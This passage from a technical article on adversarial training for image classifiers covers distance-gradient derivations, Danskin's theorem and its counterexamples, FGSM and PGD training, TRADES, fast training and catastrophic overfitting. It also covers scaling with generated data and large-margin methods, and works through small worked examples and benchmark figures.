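2. At δ*, the gradient of the size ‖δ‖ equals c∇δm for some positive number c. If the two gradients pointed along different lines, a small move along the boundary would shorten δ*. If they pointed in opposite directions, a shorter perturbation would already cause an error.
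3. The distance changes at the rate c∇δm · dδ*/dθ. By step 1, this equals −c ∂m/∂θ.

The gradient of the distance is therefore

∇d(θ) = −c ∂m/∂θ, evaluated at δ*

For the ℓ2 norm, c is 1/‖∇δm‖₂. To increase the distance, training has to lower the logit margin at the nearest error.

Ding and colleagues print this result as their Proposition 2.1 without the minus sign. The first equation of their proof requires the multiplier to be negative, but the last line gives it as positive. The linear classifier shows that the minus sign is correct. Raising b from 0 to 0.1 raises the score at (1, 0.5) from 5 to 5.1 and the distance from 1 to 5.1/5 = 1.02. The logit margin is minus the score, so ∂m/∂b is −1, and c is 1/5. The formula with the minus sign therefore gives a change of +0.02, while the printed one gives −0.02. The error has no practical consequences, because Ding and colleagues correctly recommend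 gradient descent on the loss at δ* in the remark after the proposition.

The logit margin has a kink wherever two wrong classes tie for the highest wrong-class score, and Ding and colleagues found its gradients unstable in training. They replace the highest wrong-class score with the logarithm of the sum of exponentials of all the wrong-class scores, which is smooth. The gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of this smooth margin multiplied by the total probability of the wrong classes. Training for distance can therefore use cross-entropy at a perturbed input, as training on the worst-case loss does. The two methods differ in where they put the perturbed input and how much weight they give it.

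In the linear example, descending the worst-case loss at radius 0.5 moves w in the direction (0.7, 0.1), which is the sum of (0.4, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.4). The first part is the direction of the distance gradient. The second part points along w, so it only makes w longer, which lowers the loss without moving the boundary. At radius 1, where ε equals the distance, the second part is zero and the two methods move w in the same direction. At radius 1.5, the second part is (−0.3, −0.4), so the step makes w shorter.

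### What the distance gradient requires

The minimal distance has a gradient under these conditions, but its gradient behaves very differently from that of the worst-case loss. The table shows how fast each quantity changes with b for the four positive-class inputs used earlier, again with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and the ℓ2 norm.

| Input | Distance d | Lowest score within ε = 0.5 | Change in worst-case loss per unit of b | Change in d per unit of b |
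|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −5.5 | −0.996 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.818 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 2.5 | −0.076 | 0.2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 7.5 | −0.0006 | 0.2 |

The input (−1, 0) is misclassified, so its distance is 0 and stays 0 when b changes slightly, which means the distance gives no gradient there. An untrained network with ten equally common classes gets about nine inputs in ten wrong, so the distance would initially give a gradient for only one input in ten. Ding and colleagues therefore use an ordinary classification loss for misclassified inputs. The worst-case loss doesn't need this addition because its gradient is largest on these inputs.

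The last row shows why the distance also needs a cap. The input (2, 1) is ten times as far from the boundary as (0.2, 0.1), yet both have the same influence on b. Maximising the mean distance could therefore push safe inputs even further away while fragile ones stay where they are. Ding and colleagues instead minimise max(0, d_max − d), which ignores an input once its distance exceeds d_max. The worst-case loss already has a soft cap, because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the worst score within ε rises. The distance objective avoids a fixed attack radius, but someone still has to choose d_max, the distance beyond which extra robustness no longer counts.

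The factor c can make the distance gradient very large. If w is (0.03, 0.04) instead of (3, 4), the boundary and all four distances stay the same, but the distance gradient becomes 100 times larger, because the same absolute change in w or b now moves the boundary 100 times as far. In a neural network, c is infinite when a new region of errors is about to appear close to x, because the margin has a local peak there that just reaches zero, and ∇δm is zero at the peak. Ding and colleagues exclude this case with an assumption about a matrix of second derivatives. By contrast, the weight that cross-entropy gives the margin gradient can't exceed 1.

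Finally, the derivation needs a point on the decision boundary, and an attack usually stops short of it or beyond it. Ding and colleagues call finding δ* intractable in general. They approximate it by running PGD and then lengthening or shortening the perturbation until the margin is zero. The resulting point is on the boundary but usually isn't the nearest error, and lowering the margin there may do nothing for the nearest one. Ding and colleagues note that adversarial training at a fixed radius also relies on a search that isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, but an unfinished PGD search still gives a usable gradient.

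### When several perturbations tie

The simple form of Danskin's theorem requires a unique maximiser. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser, even if there are several, lowers the worst-case loss φ as long as that gradient isn't zero. Their proof shows that φ rises in the direction of the gradient. If φ were differentiable, this would imply that it falls in the opposite direction. But where several perturbations tie for the highest loss, φ can have a kink and rise in both directions.

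In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample. Cevher, one of the coauthors, gives a very short version in a *Mathematics of Data* lecture (2023). Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ attains it. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step against it, to θ = −0.1, raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1. A linear classifier has the same kink under the ℓ∞ norm. Its lowest score within the radius contains the term −ε|w₁|, so when w₁ is zero, all permitted changes to the first coordinate are equally harmful.

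In the lecture's example, θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have lowered the worst-case loss. With two parameters, a step against the gradient at one maximiser can fail to lower the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂, tie for the highest loss, and their losses have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The table shows the rates of change for four directions.

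| Step in θ | Loss at δ₁ | Loss at δ₂ | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), against the gradient at δ₁ | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1), against the gradient at δ₂ | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| (0, −0.5), against the average gradient | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A step against either gradient raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate, but the direction (−1, −2) lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues find such directions with a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas. DDi runs the attack from several starting points and computes the parameter gradient at each result. It then looks for non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible, and steps in the direction opposite to that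 sum. In the example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is (0.2, 0.4), and the step points along (−1, −2). Each update needs one attack and one parameter gradient per starting point.

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem when the step is too large. If the loss at δ₁ is only 0.001 higher, a step against its gradient helps only if the step size is below 0.001. Cevher's plots in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* show that attacks from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had found the same in their restart experiment.

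Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and robustness rose faster early in training. The networks in this comparison had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over the current batch. PGD training still performed better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which are much closer to standard practice. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this, and Cevher remarks in the lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

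One possible reason is that successive steps can correct each other. Suppose the two losses in the example are linear in θ, and each step goes against the gradient of whichever loss is higher, with a step size of 0.1. The first step, against the gradient at δ₁, raises the worst-case loss by 0.1. After five steps, three for δ₁ and two for δ₂, both losses are 0.1 below where they started, and θ has moved by (−0.1, −0.2). This is the direction DDi would give, and the 3 : 2 ratio of steps matches its weights.

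This fits the version of Danskin's theorem that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states for losses that are convex in θ. In that case, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss, meaning the slope of a line or plane that touches the function from below. Steps against subgradients can temporarily raise a convex function, but they still approach its minimum if the step sizes shrink suitably. A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, so this argument suggests why PGD training works but doesn't prove that it must.

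Raina and colleagues tested DDi on text and traced most of its apparent benefit to an implementation detail. They trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it by replacing words. Accuracy under one such attack was 20.4% after ordinary training, 26.7% after PGD training and 61.1% after DDi training. But DDi rescales each parameter gradient to length 1, and the resulting model was 99.97% confident in its answers on average. The attack relies on changes in confidence, which were almost too small to detect in this model. When they divided the logits by a suitable constant before searching for adversarial examples, the DDi model's accuracy fell to 23.1%.

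Ordinary training with rescaled gradients produced a similar effect, with 53.0% accuracy before the correction and 21.4% after it, so the gain didn't require the better descent direction. With seven PGD steps per training attack instead of three, DDi had 40.1% accuracy before the correction and 31.2% after it, which suggests that better approximations to the maximisers produce more genuine robustness. These experiments are a reason to check the confidence of any network trained with DDi, though they don't show that the results on images have the same cause.

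The minimal distance has the same difficulty with ties. If two errors are equally near x, moving the boundary away from x at one can bring it closer at the other, so a training step that uses the gradient at only one of them may shorten the minimal distance.

### Inexact maximisers and kinks in the loss

Even without ties, PGD rarely finds the exact maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem then doesn't strictly apply, although adversarial training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues partly justify the method by noting that a local maximum is the highest point within some smaller region of S, so the theorem can apply to an attacker confined to that region. A small enough step then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but a worse example may remain elsewhere in S.

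*Amata* (2020) bounds the error that an inexact maximiser causes in the parameter gradient, under assumptions about the smoothness and curvature of the loss. It also proves that training converges if the perturbations are close enough to the maxima. This supports using approximate attacks when the loss has one clear peak. When the loss has many peaks of similar height, a perturbation can have nearly the highest loss and still be far from δ*, and its parameter gradient may be quite different.

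The attack may also find a different local maximum after each update. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that the worst-case loss can be locally smooth if the attack keeps following the same local maximum as θ changes. If the attack switches to another maximum, the gradient can jump, even for a smooth network under the ℓ2 norm. According to the paper, such jumps should be more frequent under the ℓ∞ norm.

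ReLUs violate another condition of the theorem, because a network has no ordinary gradient with respect to θ where the input of a ReLU is zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will never encounter these points, since they are a negligible share of all points. But the search for the worst perturbation can lead to them because it isn't random. In the small ReLU network used earlier, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 + 12 · max(0.25 − x₂, 0), the worst point within ℓ∞ radius 0.5 of (1, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.25), where the ReLU's input is zero.

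Replacing the 0.25 inside the ReLU with a parameter β shows the effect on training. The lowest score within the radius is 4β − 1.5, so it changes by 4 per unit of β. With the input fixed at (0.5, 0.25), the score rises by 12 per unit when β increases and stays the same when β decreases. Neither 12 nor 0 is the true rate, even though the maximiser is unique. PGD with steps of 0.2 alternated between (0.5, 0.3), where the rate is 0, and (0.5, 0.1), where it is 12. Averaging these two rates gives the true rate of 4 only with weights of 2/3 on 0 and 1/3 on 12.

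The nearest error to (1, 0.5) is at (2/3, 0.25), on the same kink, so the formula for the distance gradient fails there too. For ReLU networks with a unique nearest error, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result: some change in θ lowers the margin at δ* and increases the distance. Reducing the loss at δ* doesn't always increase the distance, although they state that it does. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.24 and changing the constant −3 to −2.99 raises the score at the old nearest error from 0 to 0.01, so that point is no longer an error. But the distance falls from 0.333 to 0.323, because a new error appears at about (0.677, 0.24). A small gradient step at the old nearest error would have increased the distance in this network, whichever of the two rates the software used for β.

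## Adversarial training at a fixed radius

Under either definition, training can compute a gradient from a single perturbed input, so the main extra computation is the search for that input. The search has to run again as the parameters change, because a perturbation that caused an error before an update may not cause one afterwards. For example, 100 epochs (passes over the data) on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take five million searches.

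### Training on minimal perturbations and on FGSM

Szegedy and colleagues reduced this computation by reusing their L-BFGS examples. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the MNIST training set, and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%. For a network of this size, the error was 1.6% with weight decay alone, which penalises large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These error rates are for unperturbed digits, so they don't measure resistance to attacks.

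The improvement also depended on perturbations that no attacker could make directly. Szegedy and colleagues saw it only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the results. They kept a separate pool of perturbed examples for each layer. Perturbing the higher layers seemed much more useful than perturbing the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that such training was "not practical at the time" because the constrained optimisation in its inner loop took too much computation. They objected to the computation L-BFGS required, not to minimal distance as a definition. But later minimum-norm attacks could also be slow. Carlini and Wagner used 200,000 gradient steps per image and target class in one comparison. At that rate, a single epoch on CIFAR-10 would take ten billion gradients. FGSM needs one gradient per image, or 50,000 per epoch.

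Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the loss on the original input and the loss on its FGSM perturbation:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

Each update takes two forward-backward passes. The pass on x produces both the input gradient g and the parameter gradient for the first half of the objective. The pass on the perturbed input produces the parameter gradient for the second half. Each update generates new adversarial examples, so training doesn't need a pool of them.

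With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this training lowered the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Error on unperturbed digits also fell, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs, for a network with 1,600 units per layer. The network's average confidence on the FGSM examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

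### Why FGSM training failed at larger radii

Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε were not robust to PGD and did poorly on unperturbed images. FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, and the networks had overfitted to them. Researchers call this *label leaking*, because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation.

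The small ReLU network used earlier shows how training can defeat FGSM without removing any errors. Let the weight 12 on its ReLU be a trainable parameter v, so the score is

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 + v · max(0.25 − x₂, 0)

For the input (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.5, FGSM moves to (0.5, 0), where the score is 0.25v − 1.5. Increasing v from 12 to 16 raises this score from 1.5 to 2.5 and lowers the loss on the FGSM example from 0.201 to 0.079. But the worst point is (0.5, 0.25), where the ReLU returns zero and v has no effect. The worst-case loss stays at 0.974, and the network still misclassifies that point.

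When ε is 0.25 or less, the attacker can't reach the region where the ReLU is active, so the score is linear over the whole ball and FGSM finds the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that the loss is often close to linear within small radii, where FGSM examples resemble PGD examples and are reasonable to train on.

### The PGD training loop

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD and trained only on the perturbed inputs. For each batch of training examples, the procedure is:

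1. Run K steps of PGD from a random start in the ball around every input, which gives each input a perturbation δ.
2. Hold δ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the parameters θ.
3. Update θ against this gradient and continue with the next batch.

Each of the K attack steps takes one forward and one backward pass, and so does the gradient in step 2. An update requires K + 1 pairs of passes, compared with one in ordinary training, so training with seven attack steps takes about eight times as much computation. Restarts would multiply the computation needed for the attack, but Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from them during training, because each input gets a new random start in the next epoch.

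The table gives the accuracy of their networks under several attacks. The transferred examples come from a separately trained copy of the network.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
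| PGD examples transferred from a copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The improvement was large, since the same CIFAR-10 architecture had 3.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD after ordinary training. But accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and Mądry and colleagues called the robustness on CIFAR-10 "still far from satisfactory".

### Network capacity and the radius

A robust network has to classify every point in the ball around each training image correctly, which can require a much more complicated decision boundary than separating the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with convolutional networks, starting with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, then repeatedly doubling the size. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training worked on the same networks. As capacity grew, the loss on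 adversarial examples fell. For the same reason, they made a standard network ten times wider for CIFAR-10.

A large radius can also cause this collapse. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved that for linear models a large enough ε makes the constant classifier optimal. They illustrate the loss with a single parameter θ. Let x = 1 be an input of the negative class with score θx, so the network is right when the score is below zero. The worst-case loss is

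log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|))

At ε = 0.6, the attacker can lower x only to 0.4. A negative θ keeps the score below zero, and the loss approaches zero as θ becomes more negative. At ε = 1.2, the attacker can move x to −0.2, where a negative θ gives a positive score. A positive θ is wrong even at the unperturbed x = 1. The best choice is therefore θ = 0, which gives every input the same score.

This theorem does not cover deep networks, but Liu and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained CIFAR-10 networks at radii up to 8/255. Over the first 2,000 updates, larger radii led to smaller gradients and kept the parameters closer to their starting values. Near the end of training, the gradients were larger than in ordinary training and did not vanish, which suggests that the parameters kept moving around a minimum instead of settling. A larger ball also allows larger jumps in the worst perturbation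 when θ changes. They got better robust accuracy, with no extra computation, by starting with a small radius and then varying it in cycles.

### TRADES

PGD training gives no direct control over the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* addresses this with TRADES, a method based on its split of robust error into natural error, which needs no perturbation, and boundary error, which does. TRADES minimises a surrogate loss for each part:

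L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the network's output probabilities instead of its final answer. The first term compares the output on x with the correct label. The second compares the outputs on x and x + δ, so it penalises any change in output within the ball, whether or not the answer on x was right. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness.

The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) shows how TRADES differs from PGD training. The input (−1, 0) belongs to the positive class but has a score of −3. Within ℓ2 radius 0.5, its score can range from −5.5 to −0.5. The attack in PGD training moves it to −5.5, making the wrong answer worse. The second term in the two-class version of TRADES depends on the product of the scores at x and x + δ, which the attack minimizes. Because the score at x is negative, the product is smallest when the perturbed score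 is −0.5, so the attack moves the input towards the correct side. Training on the second term therefore makes this wrong answer more stable, and the first term has to correct it. For the correctly classified input (0.2, 0.1), with score 1, both attacks go to the same point, where the score is −1.5.

TRADES needs one change to the attack, which is to add a little random noise before the first step. At δ = 0, the two outputs in the second term are equal, so the gradient there is zero and PGD would never move without the noise.

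The next table shows how 1/λ affects a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 7.9/255). Robust accuracy is accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| 1/λ | Accuracy without perturbation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by about four. Going from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only six more points and lowers ordinary accuracy by another five. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, ordinary accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range.

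The TRADES paper also gives an artificial example in which the two goals conflict completely. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between consecutive intervals of length ε. The best ordinary classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always reach an interval of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a robust error of 50%. The conflict arises only because perturbations can change the true class while the label stays fixed, so the example doesn't explain a trade-off on imperceptibly perturbed photographs.

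On a larger network, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack lowers these figures to 53.08% and 44.04% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, so TRADES still leads by about nine points. This result applies to the published model, not to every use of the method. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that later work found some TRADES settings produce misleading gradients, which make attacks look weaker than they should.

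An entry based on TRADES also won the defence contest in the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge. The contest scored defences by the size of the perturbations needed to fool them, and the entry's mean ℓ2 perturbation distance was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. A method that trains at a fixed radius therefore won under the smallest-perturbation definition of robustness.

### Cheaper attacks and catastrophic overfitting

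Two methods tried to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training to near that of ordinary training. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used the fact that one backward pass can compute the gradients with respect to both the parameters and the input. Their method processes each batch several times in a row, updating θ and δ together each time, so the perturbation improves while the network learns. To limit the total computation, it divides the number of epochs by the number of repetitions. The drawback is that each new perturbation comes from a gradient of the network before its latest update.

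Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) return to FGSM in *Fast is better than free*. They start from a random point in the ball, take one signed step slightly longer than ε, and clip the result to the ball. Each update requires two forward-backward passes instead of eight. The random start makes the perturbations more varied than those of plain FGSM, which always starts at x.

RobustBench lists robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 41.47% for free training and 43.21% for fast training, close to the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues. The fast network is also much smaller than the other two. On ImageNet, the faster methods lose more accuracy. With a ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, the training recipe in *EasyRobust* (2025) gave 6.32 points more AutoAttack accuracy than free training and 8.66 more than FGSM training. It also had higher accuracy on unperturbed images. Other choices in the recipe contribute to these differences,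 so the number of attack steps may explain only part of them.

One-step training can also fail suddenly, which researchers call *catastrophic overfitting*. Accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero within about an epoch, while accuracy against the one-step attack used in training stays high or rises. The failure doesn't show in the training loss because the network has changed so that the one-step attack no longer finds its errors, as happened with the larger weight v in the ReLU example. Wong and colleagues therefore check accuracy against PGD on a few training examples and stop training when it collapses.

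Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, linked the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They penalize differences in direction between the input gradient at x and the input gradient at a random point in the ball. In the ReLU network with v = 12, the score has gradient (3, 4) at (1, 0.5) and (3, −8) where x₂ is below 0.25. The cosine between these gradients is −0.54, so the penalty would be large. Their network has 43.93% robust accuracy on RobustBench, slightly above plain fast training, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is 79.84%, compared with 83.34% for plain fast training.

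A single attack step can be enough for most of training if a stronger attack follows. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits ImageNet training into two stages. In the default schedule for its tests, a network trains for 200 epochs on images reduced to 112 × 112 pixels, with one PGD step per update, and then for 20 epochs on 224 × 224 images with three steps. A reduced image takes about a quarter of the computation of a full-size one. If one forward and backward pass on a full-size image counts as one unit, the schedule takes 200 × 2 × ¼ + 20 × 4 = 180 units per training image. Using full-size images and three steps throughout would take 880.

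The strength of the attack mattered mainly in the second stage. Using three steps instead of one in the first stage left accuracy under 20-step PGD at 52.5%. In the second stage, the same change raised this accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5%, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 75.0% to 73.0%. One-step training didn't collapse in these tests, which used ε = 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

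### More data and larger networks

Robust accuracy is often much higher on training images than on test images, so additional images help. The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use labels, which suggested that unlabelled images could be enough for it. In a related approach, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary classifier to label additional photographs and then trained on those labels (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*). Their network has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench, six points more than the original TRADES network, which was slightly larger.

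Later work generated new training images with diffusion models, which randomised smoothing also uses to remove noise. The table shows RobustBench results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, is 16 times as wide as the base design, and has about 267 million parameters.

| Year | Additional training images | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
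| 2020 | None | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Real photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

With the same architecture, robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points between 2020 and 2023. The number of images can't explain the whole gain, because the 2023 result used half as many generated images as the better 2021 result. The 2023 paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, attributes the gain to a better image generator. Data can also make up for a smaller network. A PreActResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, reached 58.50% with 100 million generated images, which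 is more than the WideResNet-70-16 achieved without additional data.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) produced the last result in the table. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they measured how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. They concluded that earlier record holders had used computation inefficiently. One of their networks, a WideResNet-82-8, reaches 71.59% with only about 79 million parameters. They report that their setup beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for running the network.

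However, their scaling laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%. By their estimate, people also reach only about 90% on the perturbed images, because some perturbations within the radius change what the image appears to show. If so, part of the remaining error comes from the choice of ε and the rule that the original label stays correct, and larger networks can't remove it.

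### The best results and their cost

The 2024 network, a WideResNet-94-16 with about 366 million parameters, still leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10. The runner-up, MeanSparse, is the same network with an added operation that reduces variation in its internal features. This appeared to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operation lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest accuracy under any known attack.

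Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. Its newest model dates from 2024, according to Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the best listed AutoAttack result is 62.12%, for a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, though experience on CIFAR-10 suggests some caution about this figure. Wang and colleagues reported a higher result, 71.0%, for a network with one billion parameters. They trained it on about 1.3 billion captioned web images, while the largest earlier adversarially trained networks had about 200 million parameters. The network also beat the previous best results under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks by 14.2 and 12.9 points, although its training used only ℓ∞ perturbations.

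Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinarily trained ones on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architecture. For the models with an exact match, accuracy was lower by a mean of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, all for ℓ∞ perturbations. The CIFAR-10 average equals the drop in Mądry and colleagues' original experiment. However, it includes many older models, and the best recent ones have about 93% accuracy on unperturbed images. Some robust models also trained on images that the ordinary networks didn't have, so the comparison may understate the accuracy lost through robust training.

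### Why fixed-radius training became standard

At first, a strong reason to train at a fixed radius was that it took less computation. With a fixed number of PGD steps, every image in a batch finishes at the same time, while early minimum-norm attacks needed long searches whose length depended on the image. Faster minimum-norm attacks such as DDN have since reduced this advantage. With either kind of attack, adversarial training still takes much more computation than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 3 to 30 times as much.

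Adversarial training at a fixed radius is also easy to add to existing code. After the attack, the update is an ordinary training step on the perturbed inputs, so the same optimisers, network designs and data augmentation still work. Training for distance can share much of this code, but the worst-case loss is easier to apply to new tasks because it needs no definition of an error. For their web images, Wang and colleagues had captions instead of class labels, so they trained the network to match each image with its caption and used PGD to maximise the matching loss within the ball. To use a minimal distance, they would first have needed a rule for when a match counts as wrong.

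PGD training also withstood attacks that broke many other defences. The TRADES paper lists four earlier defences whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 fell to between 0% and 9% once attackers worked around their misleading gradients. Substitutes for the inner search that need less computation did no better. Training with Gaussian noise left 0.15% accuracy under 20-step PGD and penalising the size of the input gradient left 0%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47.04%.

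Finally, the training objective matches the main benchmark. Auto-ART credits Mądry and colleagues with defining the standard CIFAR-10 test at ε = 8/255, the radius they had used for training. RobustBench adopted the same radius to make results comparable across a field with more than 3,000 papers, so a new method that trains at 8/255 can be compared directly with earlier work. If a method instead increases the smallest perturbation that causes an error, its score on the RobustBench leaderboard doesn't improve when it protects an image beyond 8/255.

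## Training that enlarges the distance to the decision boundary

Adversarial training at a fixed radius applies the same ε to every image, whether the nearest error is 1/255 or 30/255 away. Several groups tried to train on the minimal distance d instead. This idea predates adversarial examples. The support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier from the 1990s, separates two classes with the line or plane that lies as far as possible from the closest training points. Researchers in this tradition call d the margin and their methods large-margin or max-margin training. For a neural network, each method has to estimate d in a way that training can use.

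### Estimates from a linear approximation

The cheapest estimate treats the network as if it were linear around x. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate the distance to each wrong class i as

(score of the right class − score of class i) / dual norm of the difference between their gradients

DeepFool uses the same ratio to choose its steps. Here the ratio keeps its sign, so it is negative when class i has the higher score. The loss is max(0, γ − estimate), where γ is the desired distance, and the method takes either the maximum or the sum of these losses over the wrong classes. Because of the sign, misclassified inputs also contribute a gradient, although their minimal distance is zero. The method can apply the same loss to hidden layers, with a layer's output in place of x.

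The denominator contains input gradients, which depend on the parameters, so an exact training step would need second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues avoid them by treating the denominator as a constant when computing the parameter gradient. Training then takes only 20% to 60% longer than ordinary training, and on MNIST the shortcut hardly affected accuracy. However, it changes what training optimizes. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and the input (1, 0.5), the true gradient of the distance with respect to w is (0.08, −0.06). With a constant denominator, it becomes (0.2, 0.1). The difference, (0.12, 0.16), points along w, so it makes the scores larger without moving the boundary.

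The estimate also depends only on the scores and slopes at x. If the right class leads by 1 and the gradient difference has norm 0.1, the estimated distance is 10, even if the slope becomes much steeper nearby and an error lies 0.1 away. Elsayed and colleagues tested their networks only with FGSM and a repeated version of it. On ImageNet, accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.1 was 44%, compared with 33% after ordinary training. But when Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, trained VGG-16, a fairly small image network, with this loss on the input layer, it had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack that combines two versions of APGD with FAB and a random search.

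Deep Defense, a method by Yan, Guo and Zhang, estimates the smallest perturbation by repeated linear approximation, as DeepFool does, and trains the network to make that perturbation larger by differentiating through it. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) describes such repeated estimates as potentially more accurate but more demanding to compute. Repetition improves the estimate for the small ReLU network from earlier sections, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 + 12 · max(0.25 − x₂, 0). At (1, 0.5), the first linear approximation gives an ℓ∞ distance of 2/7, or 0.286, but the network still classifies the predicted boundary point correctly. A second approximation at that point raises the estimate to 0.325, close to the true distance of 0.333.

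Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein instead changed the network so that the linear formula becomes exact. A ReLU network is linear within a region around each input. If the nearest error lies inside that region, the formula gives the true distance, and training can increase it directly. In the small network, the linear region around (1, 0.5) ends at x₂ = 0.25, only 0.25 from the input, so it doesn't contain the predicted error 0.286 away. If the kink were at x₂ = 0.2, the region would extend 0.3 and the formula would be exact. Training therefore has to move both the region's edges and the decision boundary away from the input. Ding and colleagues note that this method works only for ReLU networks and had improved robustness only to small perturbations.

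### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues replaced the linear estimate with an attack. Their Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training starts from the objective

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x, y)) over correctly classified inputs + β · Σ L(θ, x, y) over misclassified inputs

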